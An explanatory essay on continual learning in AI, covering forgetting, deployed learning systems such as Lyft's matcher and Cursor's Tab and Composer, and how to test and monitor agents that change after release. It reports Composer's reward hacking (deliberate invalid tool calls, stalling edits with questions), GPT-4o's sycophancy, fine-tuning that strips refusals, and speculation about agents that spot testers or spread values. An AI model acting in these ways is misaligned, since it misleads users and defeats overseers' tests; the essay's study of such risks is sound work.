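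Learning from their own attempts may not be enough to protect every kind of model from forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot models that learned this way, through reinforcement learning, forgot little, but they also had large-scale pretraining and used LoRA. When the researchers removed any one of the three, catastrophic forgetting returned. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) has since examined failures of self-distillation in models that reason before they answer.

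### Storing a document in the weights

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models with up to 3 billion weights that continue to train on a long document as they read it. Each model attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything older in its weights.

As it reads, the model tries to predict each next token. After every 1,000 tokens or so, it averages the gradients of its errors and updates its weights:

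Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over the latest 1,000 tokens)

where *W* stands for the weights that can change and η sets the size of the step. A document of 128,000 tokens therefore produces about 128 updates. The starting weights, W₀, come from a form of meta-learning. During the original training, the researchers had the model make these updates on each practice text, and chose the W₀ that gave the best predictions along the way. Without that preparation, the updates hardly helped in a small trial.

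To protect earlier knowledge, the updates change only the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the largest model predicted text slightly better than a Transformer with attention to the whole document and ran 2.7 times as fast.

It did not retain the exact wording of the document. At the same length, it retrieved a hidden passkey 6% of the time, a hidden number 5% and a long identifier 3%, compared with 99%, 86% and 64% for the Transformer with full attention. A model with the same short attention window and no weight updates scored 7%, 5% and 5%, so the updates did not improve exact recall. A CodeBot built this way might learn the general style of a codebase but still get the name of a function wrong.

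The method also shows that weight changes can be temporary. If the system returns to W₀ before each new document, every user starts from the version the testers had, as with an agent whose notes are wiped between tasks.

### Retraining a large, capable model

All four methods were tested on models far smaller than the leading ones. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) at the information company Thomson Reuters worked on a much larger scale. They further trained two already capable open models, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights and Qwen3.6 with 35 billion, for legal, tax and journalistic work. They updated all the weights, and at each stage they took steps to preserve the model's existing abilities and tested whether it had kept them.

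The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5 across the team's tests, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For the smaller one, a comparison with the original Qwen model shows what changed:

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B | Thomson-1.0-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, average | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Tax work, average | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| General agent tasks | 80.3 | 85.8 |
| Coding | 39.8 | 37.4 |
| Maths | 87.5 | 86.7 |
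| Political neutrality | 78.5 | 98.5 |
| Robustness | 48.7 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 89.2 | 89.1 |

The team claims to have almost eliminated forgetting. The table mostly supports this, although the coding score fell by 2.4 points. Some abilities the team hadn't targeted improved, which surprised them. This is good for the product, but it also means the training had effects its developers didn't plan.

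The safety scores held steady or rose, but the team had deliberately trained for this, using written statements of the values the model should follow. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London retrained the small Qwen model to change its values. The resulting model, Snowdon, scored 91.5 for political neutrality but only 35.6 for coding, so retraining a model's values can apparently weaken its programming. The developers ran these tests themselves, and independent testers might find weaknesses they missed.

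Thomson's training was also very different from learning on the job. People selected the data, trained the model in stages and tested the result. The whole programme cost about $40 million, but the final training run for the large model took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The low cost of that run is encouraging for freezing agents, because a developer who can retrain a model this cheaply can replace a frozen version fairly often and test each replacement before release.

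### Whether refusals survive harmless lessons

Emergent misalignment comes mainly from bad lessons, but harmless lessons can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model would then follow almost any harmful instruction. When they fine-tuned models on popular collections of harmless questions and answers, this also weakened the models' safety training, though less severely.

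The delivery example suggests a reason. If the new data contains no requests that the model should refuse, the training does nothing to counter changes that make refusals less likely. Similarly, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

Shenfeld and colleagues' detailed scores suggest that habits from the later stages of training may be especially fragile. Their three runs of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by 1 to 7 points and its score for following instructions by 18 to 39 points. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests at about the same stage as they teach it to follow instructions, so refusals could be just as fragile. But none of the six tests included harmful requests, so the experiment can't confirm this.

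Thomson's result for adversarial testing was 89.2 before the further training and 89.1 after it, which shows that safety training can survive a great deal of further training when developers work to preserve it. An agent that updated its weights at a customer's office would need the same protection with every update, and nobody would be there to check the results.

### Using context to protect the weights

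A model's weights need to change less if it can already get the right answer from its context. If the delivery model could read a note that route B takes 30 minutes longer than its estimate, it would answer 40 minutes. The error and gradient would be zero, so the estimate for route A would not change.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports catastrophic forgetting in neural networks when large errors caused large changes to the weights and when training presented related items together.

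In a 2026 machine learning conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan proposed that in-context learning could also help a model identify which task it is doing, so that training could direct its changes to the relevant weights. In the delivery example, training would change *b* and leave *w* alone. Chan announces new results on this hypothesis in the abstract but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

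*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) makes a stronger claim, which links forgetting to how much information about the current task can reach the weights a network uses. Telling *K* equally likely tasks apart takes log₂ *K* bits of this information, or three bits for eight tasks. The paper reports that methods with no way to pass it to the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, forgot a substantial amount, while methods with ample room for it forgot nothing. One of the methods that forgot nothing, the hypernetwork, uses a second network to generate weights for each task. A general agent would have to work out for itself which task it faced.

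A model can also forget what it learned in context, as the collapse in the Manchu and Kalamang test showed. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind of forgetting. The information about an earlier task is still in the context, but later tasks reduce its influence on the answer. More examples of each task reduce random error but not the interference between tasks, which is worse when the tasks are similar. On this account, CodeBot would be more likely to confuse two package managers than a package manager and a tax form.

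### What forecasters expected

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' inability to learn continually a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would take more than a few years to solve. In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

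As of October 2026, the published experiments fit Patel's forecast better than Douglas's. The new methods greatly reduce forgetting, but each still loses something, and the tests mostly involved small models and tidy data. Liu's standard for human-level learning is much higher. He told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the lesson without overwriting older ones. None of these experiments comes close. In a March 2026 position paper, van de Ven, Wang and colleagues still described catastrophic forgetting as a persistent challenge, and proposed combining weight changes with in-context learning.

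Amodei's claim is harder to assess, because AI companies don't publish all of their research. Douglas's forecast also depends on what counts as "satisfying". If an agent that learns from good notes is enough, the problem may be close to a practical solution, and HunterJay's plan needs no breakthrough in updating weights. Patel could then be right about the weights and Amodei about the product.

Even a method that forgot nothing would be expensive to offer to every user. Companies keep costs down by processing many users' requests together on one set of weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that separate weights for each user would undermine this, and that Hope can change almost all of its weights in a single session. The essay predicts that the first uses will be updates that many customers share, or private copies for companies that can afford them. The code editor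 Cursor already updates a shared model from its users' activity. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, also sees a trust problem, because customers expect software that worked yesterday to work today, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for each of them.

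## What deployed learning systems have done

An agent with fixed weights can do worse each year because the world keeps changing after its training ends. Companies that let their systems keep learning hope to avoid this decline. Several have published their results, and a few have also described what went wrong.

### Fixed models that went out of date

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how well fixed models keep their accuracy as they age. They used four standard methods for predicting numbers, none of them a language model or an agent: ridge regression (which fits a weighted sum to the data), random forests and XGBoost (which both combine many decision trees), and a simple neural network. They applied each method to 32 datasets, giving 128 model-dataset pairs. The data covered weather in Basel, patients' waits at hospital clinics, flight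 delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares.

The researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments on past data for each pair. Each time, they picked a release date at random, trained the model on the year before it and tested the model again at a random later date. They then calculated

E(d) = squared error *d* days after release ÷ squared error at release

using averages for both errors. If a model's typical error at release was ten minutes, a ratio of 2 would mean that it had grown to about 14 minutes.

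They found degradation in 91% of the pairs. They had chosen records without sudden jumps and kept only models that started out accurate, so a crisis or a bad model is unlikely to explain the decline. But the paper gives no threshold for degradation, so the 91% may include slight declines.

How well a model held up over time depended heavily on its type. On one dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the accuracy of a ridge regression trained on the same records hardly changed. Other models kept a reasonable average error while their individual errors became more erratic, and a company that checked only the average would miss this. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had bigger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year.

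Vela and colleagues point out that regular retraining, an obvious remedy, needs a constant supply of correct answers and a reliable signal of when to retrain. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting when done automatically, and they note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automatic retraining.

The 91% figure is a poor forecast for a frozen coding agent because, unlike a flight-delay model, the agent can read current documentation. But people may want both stable behaviour and lasting accuracy from a frozen system, and the study shows that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Each model kept giving the same output for the same input while its predictions became less accurate.

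### A ride-hailing service that learns from each trip

In early 2020, as the pandemic upset the balance between drivers and riders, Lyft began to rebuild the system that matches them. It launched the new version in all its markets in late 2021. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), Lyft's team describes it as the first documented ride-hailing matcher that learns in real time. Earlier systems learned from stored records and then ran unchanged for about a week.

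Every few seconds, Lyft pairs all the waiting riders with free drivers at once. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from rider 1 and 10 minutes from rider 2, while driver B is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 5 from rider 2. If rider 1 gets the nearest driver, B, the two drivers spend 2 + 10 = 12 minutes driving to pickups. Sending A to rider 1 and B to rider 2 takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

Each trip also moves a driver to another part of the city, which affects who is available later. The system therefore keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much a driver in situation *s* can expect to earn over the next few hours. A situation might be Oakland at 7 am. After a trip, the system revises the estimate:

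V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *r* is the fare, *s′* is the driver's situation at the destination, *d* is the length of the trip, γ makes later earnings count for less, and α sets how far one trip can move the estimate. Suppose the estimate is $225 for Oakland and $200 for the destination, the fare is $45, and later earnings count in full. The trip was worth $45 + $200 = $245, which is $20 more than the Oakland estimate. If α is 0.1, that estimate rises by $2. When a driver waits without a fare, the estimate falls. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and came back down within days.

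Only these dollar estimates change. The program that uses them to make matches follows the same procedure every time, and the team decided against deep neural networks for the estimates because the networks weren't transparent enough for such a critical service. Lyft therefore lets its system keep learning but restricts what it can learn. A bad estimate could send a driver to the wrong neighbourhood, but the system couldn't learn to deceive a passenger. A general agent would be hard to build this way, because a language model stores its skills and the way it treats people in the same weights.

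Lyft tested the new matcher by switching whole regions back and forth between it and the old one, a design known as a switchback experiment. Lyft couldn't give the new matcher to half of the riders because both halves would have shared the same drivers, so if it moved drivers to better places, the comparison group would have benefited too. In a simplified version of the design, the team chooses at random which system runs in the first of two time slots, runs the other in the second, and reverses the order the following week. The team discarded the data from just before and after each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle because drivers need time to spread out, so the slots had to last more than four hours.

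With the new system, cases where Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, riders' cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The trial supports the claim that the new system worked better, but the revenue estimate also depends on Lyft's internal models.

We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from continued learning, because the new matcher both looked ahead and kept learning, while the old one did neither. Drivers' expected earnings follow strong daily and weekly patterns, so a version that looked ahead using last month's estimates might have achieved much of the gain. Lyft didn't test such a version, though Behdin and colleagues present its results as a success for continual learning.

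### A code editor with new weights every two hours

The code editor Cursor changes the weights of the language model behind Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company has a lot of evidence about which suggestions people want.

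Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of any further edits the model could propose elsewhere in the code.

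The training algorithm can compute valid weight updates only from suggestions that the current weights produced. Suppose one version of Tab keeps offering to rename variables, and users keep refusing. Once an update stops these offers, more records of refused renamings are of little use for identifying the new version's mistakes. Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect relevant data. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

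The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Assuming users were doing a similar amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was mostly that they had fewer suggestions to ignore. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49.

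The acceptance rate is also an imperfect measure of quality. GitHub, which makes the rival assistant Copilot, warns in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's model avoided part of that problem by making fewer suggestions. People can also accept code that turns out to be wrong.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same practice for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses those rewards to update all the weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results show no significant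 decline. The team prefers real interactions to simulated ones because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer.

In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these small changes.

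Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the team had been discarding examples in which it made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. The team started counting invalid calls as bad examples. In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

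Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, and all its users can share them, so one could describe it as a series of frozen agents released in quick succession. Behdin and colleagues nevertheless use Tab, which Cursor updates in the same way, as a leading example of continual learning. In the week an outside tester spent examining one version of Composer, Cursor could release and replace 33 newer ones.

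### What the companies' figures can support

Cursor could test the value of continued learning more easily than Lyft, because its users don't compete for drivers as Lyft's do. It could keep a copy of its current weights, give that copy to a random group of users for six months, and give everyone else the updates. If the gap between the two groups' results kept growing, the updates would be the likely cause. Cursor hasn't published such a trial, and its comparisons with an earlier model can't show whether any gain came from continued updates or from a single good round of training.

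The figures show that a company can update a language model several times a day at a very large scale without driving its customers away. They are much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because the companies chose what to measure and publish. They provide almost no evidence about rare harms, which an average acceptance rate would hide.

A company has less reason to exaggerate its mistakes, so its accounts of failures deserve more trust. We still can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen, because companies probably report mainly the failures that users have already noticed.

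### Feedback that rewarded flattery

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Tay became the standard warning about letting hostile users influence a chatbot. Friendly users can also make a model behave worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model it was then using in ChatGPT.

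The updated GPT-4o model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

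OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

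OpenAI's staff collected user feedback, trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it and released it with fixed weights, so the model wasn't learning from users as they talked to it. Supporters of frozen agents recommend a similar process, but with narrow training instead of broad. OpenAI still released a faulty model because nobody had included a test that would have caught the fault. Keeping fixed versions made the repair easier, since the company could go back to an earlier one.

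The incident also weakens an argument that Jackson and colleagues make for learning from real users. They accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but think it will succeed less easily because people trying to get work done are harder to satisfy than an automatic score. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, but people may not object when a chatbot flatters them.

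### A habit that outlived its model

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" was much less serious, but it lasted for months. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so in November 2025 OpenAI looked for verbal tics in its answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced an even larger one.

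Responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then checked the reward it had designed to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without those words.

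The company had applied this reward only to training examples that carried the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the model mentioned goblins more often in those examples, its mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion in examples without the instructions. Here a narrow lesson spread in a commercial product without anyone intending it.

The habit then passed to later models. OpenAI trains new models partly on answers that earlier ones wrote, and when it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics. In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered examples that mentioned these creatures out of its training data. By then it had already started to train GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though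 it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures.

Freezing each version did not stop this, because the habit passed to the next version through the training data. A developer who regularly replaces a frozen agent, and trains each replacement on its predecessor's work, could pass on faults in the same way. Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but a slight preference for careless security checks would be much harder to find and might persist through several generations of models before anyone looked for it.

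### What assistants keep between sessions

Commercial assistants other than Claude Code also keep information between sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues list the memory in ChatGPT, written "skills" that an agent can load as needed, and collections of documents that it can search. A company can keep a separate store for each user or one shared store of what its agents learn.

Some of what a system retains is purely factual, such as a customer's billing record or a program's access key for an online service, and matters mainly in a few situations. Other memories can affect an assistant's manner in every conversation. OpenAI reported that user memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Two people talking to the same version of GPT-4o may therefore have received different amounts of flattery.

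Going back to an earlier version doesn't necessarily remove these differences. A rollback replaces the weights but leaves an assistant's memories of its users in place, so a company that wanted to restore the exact system it had tested would also have to delete those memories.

### Whether a fixed policy is any safer

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative" to systems that keep learning, despite the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. When the world changes, they say, a company must either let the policy degrade, perhaps dangerously, or have people repair it, which brings its own risks. They add that safety rules also change, and that a learning system might adapt to a new rule without a complete retraining.

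The first half of this argument has some support. Vela and colleagues found widespread degradation in the models they tested, and Behdin and colleagues report that a fixed controller for a simulated pendulum failed as the pendulum's joint rusted, while one that kept learning kept working. But a drop in performance isn't always dangerous. An outdated controller on a factory robot could injure someone, while an outdated forecast of flight delays is only less useful. Some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate for years, so a company might be able to choose a model that ages slowly.

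Learning systems still need human intervention, and their learning may leave people less time to intervene. People at Cursor had to notice that Composer was avoiding edits and correct its reward. An early version of Lyft's matcher didn't account for some details of the market and recommended poor matches in many cases.

Behdin and colleagues limit their position to systems with a reward signal that their operators can trust. They concede that a worn-out sensor could give a robot misleading data and corrupt whatever it learned. Their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and accepted suggestions. GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were the same kind of signal, and they reliably showed what users liked in the moment, but not whether the answers were good for those users. Perhaps nobody has a signal that meets the paper's condition for a general agent that gives personal advice.

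The paper supports its safety claim with argument and citations to research on safe learning methods, but none of its three case studies compares the harm done by fixed and learning systems. Its practical advice is more cautious than the claim: companies should monitor a learning system continuously and keep a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. A natural fallback is an earlier version whose behaviour the company already knows, which is what OpenAI used when it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

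## Testing a system that changes after the test

Tests establish only a limited amount, even about a frozen system. When a learning agent changes so much that its test results no longer apply, how much that matters depends on what the tests had established.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose evaluators give a frozen agent 3,000 separate tasks and it never does anything dangerous. Let *p* be the true chance of a dangerous action on one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results is

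(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.

Cursor's Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 400,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from fewer tests. They studied the probability that each query would produce a particular bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast problems, such as a model helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

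All these figures apply only to the copy that the evaluators tested, and to inputs like the ones they used. An agent that adapts also brings its past to each task. Suppose its first month could differ in thirty ways, each with two possibilities, such as whether a user praised or criticized a certain answer. That allows

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

different histories. Testing one every second would take 34 years.

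This number overstates the problem, because evaluators can test a sample of histories, just as pollsters question a sample of voters. If they could draw 3,000 histories at random from those that real users will produce, and none ended badly, they could again put the failure rate below about 0.1%, this time as a share of histories. But each trial would cover a month of experience instead of one task. Evaluators also have to invent the histories, because the real ones don't exist before release, and it's hard to know how realistic the invented ones are.

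In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez imagines three ways six months of learning could make CodeBot's test results out of date. CodeBot might learn how to exploit security flaws from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might refuse fewer requests because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to be legitimate. It might also learn to recognize testers by their formal, systematic questions and be more careful with them than with anyone else, in which case even a new test could be misleading.

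### Losing the last move

Developers filter a model's training data, train it to refuse harmful requests and then test it. These measures work partly because nothing that comes later can undo them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage, and argues that developers lose it when an agent learns in deployment. The abstract of a keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, similarly points out that many current alignment training techniques assume a single base model that doesn't change.

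Automated tools can now test a model for misbehaviour in thousands of scenarios. If an agent's conduct depends on months of memories, auditors would have to supply those memories too. They could write a memory bank as large as a real one, but the researcher Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, thinks it would be much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect in it. In a real memory bank, a decision in March might lead to a complaint in April and a new rule in May. Companies could instead audit copies of the agent at intervals during deployment, which would be expensive. Or they could audit the agent without memories and hope that the results still hold once it has them. The post expresses cautious optimism that this would be good enough for agents that store what they learn as text and can't change very much.

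A developer could also give an agent a small amount of character training each day before the updated version returns to its users, as the post suggests. Cursor's release cycle would leave time for this, but the results so far suggest that such repairs may be incomplete.

### Three ways an agent's goals might change

The same post describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. The arguments for all three are about agents that mostly don't exist yet, and the evidence for them varies.

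The best-supported concern is that lessons from deployment, which the developer doesn't choose, would generalize in ways that nobody controls. Shao and colleagues found something similar in models that made up their own training tasks. All of these models became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on two 7-billion-weight models, testing every ten steps, and safety declined gradually throughout. Another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterwards.

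Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These results are good evidence that self-training can weaken an agent's safe habits, but they don't show that any of these models acquired a new goal.

The second possibility is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare. Similarly, an agent trying to be helpful, harmless and honest will find that these aims sometimes conflict, and it might settle this by ranking one above the others. A new understanding of the world could have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological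 continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about your own future while being indifferent to other people's.

A model without memory loses any such conclusion when the session ends, but a learning agent could save it and build on it. An agent might still think about how to achieve a goal without ever asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The paper argues that planning involves judging subgoals, so the agent will have the habit of questioning goals anyway. The argument depends on whether the agent would go on to question its highest goals, and the paper acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with it about what would trigger systematization. Its case rests on analogies with human philosophers, and it cites no experiment in which an agent's values changed in this way. It also argues that some of these changes would be improvements.

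The third possibility is that values spread from one running copy of an agent to others. Mallen argues that the values most likely to spread are dangerous ones, because only a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape future copies. There is some evidence that values can spread through people. Adele Lopez has described chatbot characters, which she calls "spiral personas", that encourage users to share prompts that bring up the same character in other conversations. With shared memories, values could spread without a person in between. Skills and habits already pass between models. For example, Mistral Large improved by reading Claude Sonnet 5's rules, and OpenAI's models inherited a fondness for goblins. Neither case involved a model trying to spread its goals.

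### What makes learning more or less risky

How serious these problems are depends partly on whether an agent's updates are bounded. The post calls updates unbounded if the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. Limiting storage isn't enough to bound them, because even a small file can have a large effect on behaviour. Stored strategies alone made a coding agent refuse far less often.

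It also matters whether people can read what the agent has learned, as they can with notes but usually not with weights. This is a difference of degree, because researchers can interpret some weight changes, and a million notes would be too many for anyone to read.

Finally, copies can learn individually or share what they learn. If a million copies of CodeBot share one memory, testers have only one system to examine, but a bad lesson can reach every customer. Giving each copy its own memory keeps a bad lesson with one customer but leaves testers with a million different systems to examine.

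The post presents updates that are unbounded, opaque and shared as the most worrying. It describes learning through text as preferable, but an agent whose personality is stored in a few files could reproduce itself by copying them, without stealing any weights. The post says AI companies probably won't offer the public agents with unbounded, opaque updates if readable notes are good enough for most office work, though competition from open-source developers could change that. The hardest research, such as work on cancer, might require unbounded changes to the weights, in which case companies might keep those agents for internal use and trusted partners.

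### Testing the path as well as the starting point

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a learning system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes with experience. The full internal state, *z*, is too large to be useful for this, and its parts differ between systems. They therefore use a behavioural profile, *b*, which records capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Evaluators would then try to map the profiles a system could reach and forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

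To map CodeBot's possible profiles, they would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies learn in parallel:

1. Each copy starts from the release version and works through a long series of sessions. Testers script some of these. In others, simulated users react to what CodeBot does, or CodeBot chooses its own next task.
2. CodeBot receives feedback and learns from it, as it would in real use.
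3. At regular intervals, the testers switch off its learning and measure its abilities and tendencies.
4. They switch the learning back on and continue.

The third step also prevents a problem that Barez raises with constant testing. A learning agent might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

The sandbox records would then serve as training data for a monitor. The monitor would use a copy's current state and upcoming interactions to predict the copy's later profile and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

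They also explain why all this might fail, using ideas from the mathematics of changing systems. One danger is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of CodeBot start out differing by a tiny amount, d₀, and the difference doubles every session. After *s* sessions it is

d(s) = d₀ × 2ˢ

which is about a million times d₀ after 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten sessions. This is why weather forecasts fail at long range even though meteorologists understand the equations well.

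A learning system might also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Giving refunds to win high ratings might be one, because each success would reinforce it. The sandbox won't reveal this pattern if no simulated customer asks for an undeserved refund. A single bad run would prove that a dangerous attractor exists, but testers can't rule one out however many good runs they see. An attacker could search for the rare inputs that lead the system into one.

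Pacchiardi and colleagues ran no experiments. They present chaos and multiple attractors as plausible in learning agents but haven't demonstrated either. Other researchers have tried parts of the plan. Shao and colleagues' customer service simulation was in effect a very small sandbox, and the agent suddenly collapsed in it, which suggests that forecasting could be difficult. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far 23 models departed from their usual assistant character during long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, and the drift didn't build up steadily. Summarizing the session's history didn't reliably remove it, but a single prompt largely restored the intended manner.

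*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience, using a measure that separates learning from what a model could already do. Agents often read too much into their latest observations, and simply keeping past events in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems. The benchmark measures gains in performance, though, so an agent could do well on it while becoming less willing to refuse harmful requests.

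If chaos or hidden attractors turn out to be common, Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that avoid them. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes differences shrink. If a difference halves every session, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten. But such an agent would also tend to lose what it learned early on. Developers could also stop an agent from accumulating more experience than forecasts can reliably cover, or pause or reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. Another option is to adjust how much the agent seeks novelty. Seeking more makes it explore more but also makes it harder to predict. An agent that avoids surprises is steadier, though it may get stuck in a bad pattern.

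Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that filters on an agent's output may not be enough, because they could miss a new ability or detect it too late. Retesting after every lesson works for a system that learns one well-defined task at a time, but it isn't feasible for a general agent that learns separately from each user. They agree that nobody can fully test today's agents before release, because users can build new ones around any model, but think that testing trajectories would help with this problem. A more serious objection is that every general-purpose learning system may be chaotic or have many attractors. They accept that this is possible and say that only experiments can settle it.

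### Limits on drift

Barez suggests a simpler rule. An agent could keep learning as long as its behaviour stayed within a set distance of the tested version, and going further would trigger an automatic retest. This requires a way to measure the distance and to tell real drift from random variation.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built and tried a method for doing this. An auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a program scores each answer for one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sets of scores differ. After each prompt, the test updates the gambler's wealth:

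new wealth = old wealth × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] ÷ e^ε
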